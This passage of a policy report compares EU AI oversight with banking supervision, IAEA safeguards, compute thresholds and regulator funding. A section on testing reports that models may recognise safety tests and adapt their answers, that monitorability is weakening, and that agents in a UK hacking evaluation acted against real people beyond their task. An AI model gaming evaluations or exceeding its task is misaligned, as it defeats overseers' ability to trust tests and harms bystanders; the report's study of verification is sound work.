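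- before: €100 million × 50% × 10.5% = €5.25 million of capital
- after: €100 million × 57.1% × 10.5% ≈ €6 million of capital

Actual losses on the loans did not rise in the same way, so the higher weights do not seem to reflect riskier lending.

The ECB may have been correcting an existing bias. When the German authorities supervised all 43 banks, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the smaller ones did for the same borrower, yet their losses on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. The difference in risk weights disappeared after central supervision began.

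The 29 banks were much larger than the other 14, and something else could have happened to large banks around 2014. The researchers therefore compared ECB-supervised banks of similar size. Some had subsidiaries in other euro countries, so their joint teams included more foreign supervisors. These banks reported weights about two points higher than the others. The researchers also split the banks that stayed with the German authorities into larger and smaller ones and found no such change, which also suggests that size was not the cause.

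Central supervision also had drawbacks. The researchers measured how well each group's models separated good borrowers from bad ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Banks | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with the German authorities | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Moved to the ECB (larger banks only) | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Haselmann and colleagues conclude that national supervisors knew more about the banks than the ECB did. However, the models of banks under ECB supervision got only slightly worse after the change and were still better than other banks' models. The stronger sign of lost knowledge is that they didn't improve when other banks' models did.

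Risky lending also moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not supervise. The banks it did supervise cut their lending by about 10% relative to the smaller banks lending to the same company. Companies that relied on ECB-supervised banks ended up with lower sales and fewer employees. It is unclear whether the financial system became safer, because small banks are easier to close if they fail but may be worse at managing risk.

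The effect on lending seems to extend beyond Germany. In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risktaking*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues used loan records from 15 European credit registers. They found that central supervision reduced lending to high-risk companies but increased it to companies that were up to date with their payments.

### Why were local supervisors lenient?

The American and German studies both found that local supervisors were more lenient, but they differ on the reason. In the United States, local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency. State examiners apparently hesitated to be strict with banks when jobs were at risk, and some also lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped the banks would hire them.

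In Germany, supervisors favoured large banks, which can offer them better jobs and spend more on lobbying. They did not treat banks with heavy losses differently, though concern for the local economy might have led them to do so. Haselmann and colleagues therefore suspect that the supervisors acted out of self-interest. The evidence is indirect, since large banks may have fared better because they had more experts to defend their models.

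The choice of remedy depends on the reason. More money for national authorities could help if their examiners lack skills, but it would do little if the authorities want to protect local jobs or a powerful company.

### The auditors' complaints

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's own auditor, still thought the ECB too lenient when it examined in 2023 how the ECB had supervised credit risk in 2021 at a sample of ten banks with many bad loans. According to Reuters' *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023), the ECB had applied its rules inconsistently, been lenient with the riskiest banks and taken too long to make decisions on capital. The European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks’ credit risk needs improvement* (2023) adds that the ECB did not systematically use its powers against banks with poor methods for identifying bad loans.

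This is compatible with the German study, because the ECB can be stricter than the national supervisors it replaced and still fall short of what auditors expect. In its reply, the ECB (2023) defended its approach as the most effective one and pointed to a fall in bad loans. Bad loans were near a record low, but a growing economy also helps borrowers repay, so the fall alone does not show how much the ECB achieved.

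The audit also found that nine of the 22 national supervisors were not providing enough staff for the joint teams, according to the Cyprus Mail's report on the audit (2023). A central supervisor that borrows its staff can direct the people it receives but struggles to get more.

### ABLV fell between two supervisors

From 2014, the ECB directly supervised ABLV, the Latvian bank that the Single Resolution Board later declined to rescue. ABLV had less than €4 billion in assets but was among the three largest banks in Latvia. The ECB was responsible for its financial soundness, and the Latvian regulator for preventing money laundering there. In 2016 the regulator fined ABLV about €3.2 million over its anti-laundering controls, and the bank continued to operate.

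In February 2018, the American authorities accused the bank of, among other things, laundering money for customers connected with North Korea's weapons programmes. Depositors withdrew their money, and ten days after the accusation the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail. Neither of its European supervisors had stopped the conduct that led to its failure.

Central supervision had not given Latvia and Luxembourg a common way of closing a bank, so national law governed how ABLV closed. The ECB declared both ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary to be failing. ABLV went into liquidation in Latvia, but a Luxembourg court at first refused to wind up the subsidiary.

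The ABLV case helped persuade governments to create the Anti-Money Laundering Authority. But the Authority's list of firms for direct supervision might still leave out a bank like ABLV, which had banking licences in only two member states.

### The dispute over financial markets

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving more of the supervision of financial markets to EU level. ESMA would directly supervise the most important stock exchanges, the institutions that hold and transfer securities, and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers, as well as every company that provides crypto-asset services. An executive board of five independent members would decide individual cases.

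The Commission argues that supervisors who apply the same rules differently make it harder to do business across borders. It also justifies including all crypto companies by saying that they work across borders by nature and that the business is new, so the EU could build its expertise in one place from the start.

Luxembourg, Ireland and Belgium were reluctant, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents a wide-ranging legislative package*. Luxembourg's finance minister, Gilles Roth, said the plan would add complexity and cost without raising the capital Europe needed, according to Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market supervision*. The same article reports that another minister thought direct supervision was premature because ESMA had little experience of it. ESMA said in its newsletter *Spotlight on Markets* (2025) that it had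 supervised parts of the market for almost 15 years and was ready. Malta's regulator had already opposed a similar plan for large crypto companies, although France, Italy and Austria supported it, according to Reuters' *Malta's financial regulator opposes push to centralise EU crypto supervision* (2025).

The most substantial objection was that if a clearing house collapsed, the country where it was based might have to pay to rescue it, even though an EU agency had supervised it. Governments that bear the cost want control over the supervision. The Single Supervisory Mechanism has had a similar problem, because the euro area still has no common deposit insurance.

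In May 2026 the EU's six largest economies were pushing for more central supervision, according to The Irish Times' *EU's big six push to centralise financial oversight* (2026). By July, some of the six wanted limits. The table gives the positions reported in Bonini's *Financial markets* (2026) and Agence Europe's *EU27 say they are ready to reach a general approach on ‘MISP’* (2026).

| Position in July 2026 | Governments |
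|---|---|
| A strong ESMA that supervises large firms in every part of the market | France, Netherlands |
| Central supervision limited by precise criteria | Germany, Italy |
| Central supervision only of truly cross-border firms, with national supervisors doing much of the daily work | Cyprus, Denmark, Malta, Portugal, Slovenia |
| Objective criteria, with no exemptions for particular firms | Belgium |
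| Against centralisation | Luxembourg |

The member states' finance ministers agreed on a compromise on 9 October. ESMA would supervise only the most significant cross-border exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories, and at first only the most significant cross-border crypto companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Even Roth accepted it, as Tageblatt reported in *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026). The European Parliament still has to negotiate the final law with the ministers.

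The criteria were already subject to bargaining. According to sources quoted in *Council plans take Aquis, BME out of Esma oversight* (Thiruchelvam, 2026), Germany wanted to keep its main exchange operator, Deutsche Börse, outside ESMA's supervision, and the wording that achieved this also exempted three others. A group led by Euronext, which runs exchanges in several countries and competes with Deutsche Börse, called for stronger central supervision and a transition of no more than a year (Srinivasan, 2026, *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*).

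### Would the same rule suit AI?

EU financial regulation now puts a few large firms under central supervision and leaves the rest to national authorities. In banking, this works partly because about 5% of the banks hold more than 80% of the assets. Advanced AI is even more concentrated, so one supervisor can plausibly cover all the leading developers. The Commission's argument for building up crypto expertise in one place also applies to AI.

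Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises all model developers, whatever their size, whereas banking law divides banks between two levels of supervision. This avoids one of the problems in Germany, where a stricter supervisor for large banks pushed risky loans towards small ones.

A similar shift could still happen between models and products. Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises a developer's own chatbot, but a national authority supervises a product that another company builds on the same model. If the AI Office is stricter than the national authorities, a developer could leave the riskiest products to independent companies and earn money by selling them access to the model.

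Joint teams would be harder to copy. When the ECB supervises a French bank, French supervisors bring years of knowledge about it. No national authority in the EU knows a developer in San Francisco that well, so a joint team for such a developer would need people chosen for their skills, such as a specialist in cyberattacks from one country and a biologist from another. The banking model would better fit a European developer such as France's Mistral, whose team could have some French members and a coordinator from another country.

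The evidence about local leniency is also less relevant to American developers, because most member states have no large AI company to protect. The evidence matters more for France, which has Mistral, and for Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters. For most other countries, the shortage of experts is a better reason to centralise than the fear of favouritism.

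Size can also be a poor guide to danger, as ABLV showed. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority chooses firms by risk, which would suit such a model better than a size threshold, though somebody would have to assess many small developers to find the dangerous ones.

Whatever the criterion, governments will have an interest in where the threshold is set. A limit in FLOP formally treats all companies alike, but a government that wanted to spare its own developer could press for a number just above the computing power that developer had used.

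## What would an AI inspector inspect?

A FLOP limit is of little use unless somebody can check how much computing power a developer has used. Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its material, the IAEA measures it and inspectors visit the plant. An AI inspector could do much the same with chips and data centres. But the inspector would also have to examine the finished models, and nobody has an instrument that can measure a model the way the IAEA measures nuclear material.

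The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is a brief by independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General. They think outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how much of it goes into training, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures. They do not think anyone can yet reliably verify what happens inside a model.

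| Nuclear step | AI counterpart | What exists | What people have proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the material | Declare chips and data centres | National export controls on advanced chips | An international registry of chips |
| Report changes | Report training runs | Notice to the Commission of the most advanced models | Notice to an international body before training starts |
| Measure the material | Measure what the chips are doing | Figures that some companies publish voluntarily | Audited logs, tamper-detecting power meters, checks built into chips |
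| Inspect the plant | Inspect data centres and their security | Questions from regulators, and some outside evaluators whom companies invite | Routine visits by international inspectors |
| Analyse samples | Test the models | Tests by government institutes, and the AI Office's right to evaluate models | Joint tests in a neutral data centre |

### Counting chips and declaring training runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and entering it in a registry. Governments would track who holds each chip, and auditors would make random checks.

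Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because each one is a separate object. Suppose a company has secretly sold 5% of its 32,000 chips. An auditor who asks to see 60 chips chosen at random from the registry has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The check fails if the company can pass off other chips as the missing ones, so each chip's identity must be hard to forge.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which looks difficult. But a registry of chips shows only who has them. To learn how the owners use them, a regulator also needs reports of training runs.

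The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a proposal under which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model. The company renting out the computing power would check this notice before giving the developer access, much as a bank checks a customer's identity. The check would work less well for developers that own their data centres, and others could avoid it by renting computing power in a country that had not joined the system.

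Parts of this already exist in law. California's frontier AI law of 2025 lets developers design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers public bodies to verify that evidence, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. Some developers go further voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. These evaluators would be the nearest thing in AI to resident inspectors, but they would be there at the company's invitation.

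### Measuring what the chips do

A data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that runs models to answer customers' questions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing in chip-hours, with the type of work, the user and the model. The log would account for computing as a material balance accounts for plutonium. Auditors would check it, and the company would publish how much computing went into making models more capable.

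Dean and Larsen think companies under pressure could cheat the basic version of this method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of a company's computing could go unnoticed, a company with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 6,000. That may be enough to matter, just as a small percentage of the material in a large reprocessing plant may be.

Inspectors could also measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic from outside. These give some clues to what the data centre is doing, according to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would let a technical body limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a handful can answer a user's question. With slow connections,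 a company could keep serving its customers but would struggle to train a new model.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing data centres with power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and report remotely. Like the IAEA's seals and cameras, these would not rely on the owner's reports. They would show how heavily the chips were used and how much data they exchanged, but not what they were computing.

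Belfield describes a way to check for undeclared training without seeing anyone's data. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to chips chosen at random. If a chip that should be idle does not return a solution in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run.

Chips that could prove what they had computed would be better still, but experts disagree about whether anyone can build ones that rival governments would trust. The estimates the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The newest chips already have a more modest feature, called confidential computing. It lets a developer and an inspector run an agreed test program on the developer's model with the inspector's questions, so that each side learns the result but not the other's secrets. The Board warns that this protection would probably not withstand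 every attack by a state. Governments that needed more assurance could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.

Governments may resist even simple measurements, because the location and size of a data centre can be military information. Iran similarly worries about what inspectors' reports reveal to its attackers.

An inspector would also check how well a company protects its models from theft. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024 no developer had reached the third level, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable states. These checks resemble ordinary security audits, so an inspectorate could start them without waiting for new chips.

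### From 32,000 chips to 900

How much an inspector can learn by counting chips depends on how many a dangerous model needs. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips, which is a large and conspicuous data centre. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same capability would need:

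| When | Training compute | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,400 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 900 |

After one year, the run needs fewer than the 6,000 chips that a 6% error could hide in the earlier example. After about 15 months, it falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the EU's presumption.

Sixfold is a high estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three others that work out at roughly three to four times a year. It argues that these measure different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and one the cost of running it. At threefold a year, the run would still need about 3,600 chips after two years and would be just above the EU's threshold.

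Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer who tried to repeat the 10^26 run with 900 chips might not get their full benefit.

Small-scale experiments fit this explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using published methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or a little less than twice as efficient each year. The importance of data also makes inspection harder, because a developer can improve its data without buying any chips.

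### What is left of compute thresholds?

Until recently, outsiders mostly had to guess how much computing the leading models took. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, had used less than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan adds that public estimates had usually been too high.

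Two years earlier, Belfield had described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A law based on that number alone would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of them, though some may not be far above it.

Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would cover more harmless models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it could burden small developers. He put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. For most of Anthropic's models the gap is less than tenfold, which leaves little room for a threshold that includes the leaders and excludes everyone else.

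Other developers may use more. Our World in Data gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a regulator that relied on outside estimates would lack the figures it most needed.

A threshold also counts only the computing used in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving as users use more computing on each task, well beyond the most the models used per task in training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a customer with a large budget.

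Some researchers have looked for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips. But Kaplan notes that it omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

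Kaplan prefers to combine measures of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on its successors is done by AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours restricting the total computing a company uses for research. Companies would find this limit harder to avoid by making one training run more efficient, but inspectors would need logs like those Dean and Larsen propose.

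backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for plans to base an international agreement on monitoring large groups of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be among the exceptions to Kaplan's "most".

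A regulator can still count compute to decide which companies to examine first, even before there is a model to test. But compute is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe. The Commission's power to classify models below the EU threshold helps only if the Commission can find out what those models can do.

### Why a test is weaker evidence than a weighing

An AI model may behave differently during a test, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium weigh the same whether or not an inspector is watching. A model that recognises a test may give the answers the testers hope for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models may recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI has reported the same of its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer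 models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Testers can make a test more realistic, for instance by removing inconsistencies in the data that would reveal it as a test. They can also watch what a model does in real use, but that is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

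Even an honest result depends on how hard the testers tried. A model that fails to break into a computer in a hundred attempts might still succeed with better instructions or more computing power. Tillman thinks dangerous abilities are much harder to test for when models keep improving with every extra hour of computing, because testers cannot afford to spend as much as the richest users.

A positive test result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer during a test has that ability, even if it fails to do so in other tests. It is therefore easier for inspectors to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. The IAEA has similar difficulty ruling out secret nuclear plants, but it can at least measure declared material with a known margin of error.

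AI has no unit like the kilogram either. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used benchmark, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, as Understanding AI explains. Once the leading models all score about 90%, the benchmark no longer shows which is more capable. A treaty limit of "no more than 90%" would probably mean little five years later.

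Testing can be dangerous. During one of the British institute's hacking tests, AI agents with internet access acted against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An international inspectorate would need the same protections before it tested any models.

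### Is AI harder to inspect than plutonium?

The most obvious difference is that people can copy software. Stocktaking may reveal a theft of plutonium, because less of it remains, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be intact.

Even so, a thief needs chips to run the copy, and thousands of them to run it on a large scale. Tracking chips would therefore limit the use of a stolen model, though not by a criminal who needed only a few copies. Controls on the leading models may also give governments less time than they expect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the best model with published weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

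Another objection is that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same chips and often the same model serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Nuclear technology is dual-use too, since one plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but the level of enrichment gives inspectors a clue. Uranium enriched to 60% is hard to explain as reactor fuel, while a model that is good at finding software flaws helps the people who fix them as much as those who exploit them. An inspectorate could avoid judging intentions by checking only whether a developer had declared a run, tested the model and secured the weights, which would be a narrower but feasible job compared with the IAEA's.

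In other ways AI is easier to inspect. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good under nuclear export controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. A registry could therefore start with a few factories.

Companies have already bought millions of chips that no registry covers. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If total computing power grew at the same rate, the chips in use today would make up only about 16% of it in two years. Even then, a secret project might need only 900 of the unregistered chips.

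Large data centres are also hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling took 1.5 kilowatts, the run with 32,000 chips would draw 48 megawatts, which requires a major power connection and produces heat that satellites can detect. But 900 chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, comparable to a large hospital, and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The longer an agreement lasted, the less inspectors could rely on spotting large data centres.

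Besides carrying out its final training run, a secret project would still have to find or steal the efficient methods that made 900 chips enough. Developers usually find such methods through many experiments, which also take computing power. The project would also need skilled people, any of whom might talk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four ways to verify what developers do, which are audits, software, hardware and protection for whistleblowers. Protecting whistleblowers would cost far less than new chips, and an informant could report a hidden project of any size.

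## Who should govern, staff and pay for the regulator?

Inspectors can test models and visit data centres only if somebody hires them, pays them and backs their findings. The IAEA and the three European regulators handle all three in very different ways. The table gives rounded figures for counts that change often. The IAEA's budget figure comes from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

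| | IAEA | EMA | ECB banking supervision | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | 35 governments | One member per EU state, two each from the Commission, the European Parliament and patients' groups, one doctor and one vet | A chair, a vice-chair, four ECB members and one member per participating country | It has no board of its own; the 27 commissioners take the formal decisions |
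| How it votes | Simple majority, or two thirds on the budget | Two thirds of all members | Simple majority on most matters | Majority of commissioners |
| Who appoints the head | The Board, with the General Conference's approval | The board, from the Commission's candidates | The Council, on the ECB's proposal and with Parliament's approval | The Commission |
| Staff | About 2,500 (2024) | About 900 | More than 1,000, plus national staff on joint teams | More than 140 (2026) |
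| Budget | €442 million, without voluntary money (2026) | About €480 million (2024) | About €650 million (2023) | €46.5 million at the start (reported in 2025) |
| Source of money | Member states | Drug companies (about nine tenths) and the EU budget | Banks | The EU budget |

The EMA's board controls the agency's budget and work programme but does not decide on medicines. A scientific committee assesses them, and EU law forbids governments from giving its members instructions that conflict with their task. National supervisors hold 21 of the 27 seats on the ECB's supervisory board, and one who wants to protect a bank at home needs the votes of 13 other members.

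The IAEA's Board can also act over a minority's objections, as it did on Iran in September 2026. It reserves seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. A similar rule would be awkward for AI because a worldwide inspectorate would mostly inspect companies in the countries holding those seats, whereas the five recognised nuclear powers are largely free of IAEA inspection.

### When governments pay late

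The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* shows that the General Conference sets each member's share of the regular budget every year. For 2026 and 2027, the staff asked for enough to keep up with inflation. Members agreed only to keep the budget at the same amount in euros, which cut €51 million from the two-year plan.

The IAEA's regular operating budget for 2026 allocates €171.4 million, or 39%, to verification. Another €159.4 million of planned operations has no regular funding, so more than a quarter of the agency's planned work depends on voluntary donations, and donors can favour the projects they like.

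Members also pay late. Delays in 2023 caused what the IAEA called "unprecedented liquidity challenges". Its finances recovered in 2024, but by November 2025 the Director General was again warning of a serious cash shortage, according to an EU statement (2025). In June 2026 he told the Board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of those with the largest shares, had not yet paid, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under the Statute, a state loses its vote only when it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years, so governments can delay for a long time with little penalty.

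Some governments withhold money to make a political point. In 1982 the United States suspended its participation in the IAEA and its payments to the agency for several months after the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. In July 2026 the United States owed the United Nations about $2 billion from previous years and was withholding money partly for ideological reasons, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026). It paid $725 million in September (Reuters, *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*, 2026).

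The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also sends inspectors into member states, was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its head told staff that operations would pause in December, and it may have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). American support for an agency's goal does not guarantee American funding, as the State Department had said that the two agencies affected directly advanced American security, according to *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026).

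An AI regulator that divided its costs as the UN does would rely on the United States for 22% of its budget and on China for 20%, and these are the two countries whose developers it would most need to inspect. If both withheld a year's contribution, it would lose about five months of funding.

### When industry pays

Companies are more reliable payers, because they need the regulator's approval to do business. But a regulator that depends on their fees may start to treat them as customers. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, for example, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of its income. A US Senate subcommittee found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the office's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the office had not forced it to improve its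 lending. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

The evidence from medicines is weaker. American drug companies' fees came with deadlines for the FDA, and researchers still dispute whether those deadlines led to unsafe approvals. The EMA shares its fees with the national agencies that assess drugs as rapporteurs, so they too have an interest in a steady flow of applications, but a company pays the EMA whether or not its drug is approved.

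The Office of Thrift Supervision was unusually vulnerable because a bank could switch to another regulator and take its fees with it. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office from another federal regulator in 2007. An AI developer could not escape the AI Office without leaving the European market, but there are so few leading developers that each would provide a large part of the money. If five of them shared the cost equally, each would pay 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid.

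An annual levy seems safer than a fee for each approval. The ECB charges banks according to their size and risk, so it loses no income by being strict. The Commission charges the largest online platforms a similar levy under the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the calculation, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their fees because the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act. A levy on AI developers would therefore need a clear basis in the AI Act. It also shouldn't depend on profit, because a loss-making leading developer would then pay nothing.

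### What the AI Office can recover

The AI omnibus lets the AI Office reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff and equipment, from a company that has broken the rules. Suppose ten officials, each costing €100,000 a year, spend a year investigating a chatbot and use €500,000 of computing power. The Office can bill the company €1.5 million on top of any fine if they establish a breach, but European taxpayers cover the cost if they don't.

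The right to recover costs will be of limited help. The Office has to pay its staff long before it can recover anything, so it cannot use the money to build a team for its first cases. The right also covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises under Article 75, and not general-purpose models, whose evaluations are likely to be among the Office's most expensive work.

A regulator that can charge only the companies it finds guilty could be tempted to find them guilty. The same law limits this temptation by sending fines to the EU's general budget, and the company can challenge the finding in court. For high-risk systems that need an independent assessment before sale, the company pays the assessor directly, whatever the result (European Parliament and Council).

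### Can the AI Office hire the people it needs?

In May 2024 the Commission said the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office had about 125 staff in 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. In 2026 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had "more than 140", including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe).

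Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. Stan gave 36 in July, and a New York Times report that Uuk summarises gave about 40 in September. Around 1 August, the safety and compliance units together had 71 people, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to become available in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people, who may well be the same recruits.

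If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, far fewer than the 200 that the German MEP Axel Voss demanded for them in December 2024. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The new posts are also for contract staff. The preamble to the omnibus asks for enough permanent employees with deep technical expertise, but it does not bind the EU's budget negotiators.

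Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the obstacles to recruitment in 2025. The Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office can employ only EU citizens, and it was under pressure to balance nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

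The UK AI Security Institute has found it easier to recruit. The figures below all date from 2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | More than 125 |
| Starting money | £100 million | €46.5 million |
| Nationality | Nearly any, for many technical jobs | EU citizens only |
| Pay | Can exceed the usual civil-service rates | Fixed EU pay scales |

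At least two people left the Office for the Institute that year. But the Institute has no law to enforce, so it can spend most of its effort studying models, while the Office also needs lawyers who can defend a fine in court. Unlike the Institute, the Office can compel a developer to hand over a model.

The EU could copy some of the British arrangements without changing the Office's legal form. Paying 50 specialists €150,000 more each would cost only €7.5 million a year. Dropping the citizenship rule would probably help more, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models are British, American, Canadian or Chinese. Governments might object, however, to foreigners handling security secrets. For now, the Office can bring in outside evaluators and consult its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

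### Promoting a technology while policing it

A regulator has a dual mandate if it must promote a technology as well as police it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had one from 1954, when Congress told it to encourage civilian nuclear power and to license the plants. By the early 1970s critics thought the commission was favouring promotion over regulation. In 1971 a federal court ruled that it had not properly applied a new environmental law to its licences. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work.

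Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development. Safety was one reason for the split, but after the oil crisis of 1973 the government also wanted an agency that could concentrate on new sources of energy. The presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island still found traces of the old promotional outlook in the new regulator.

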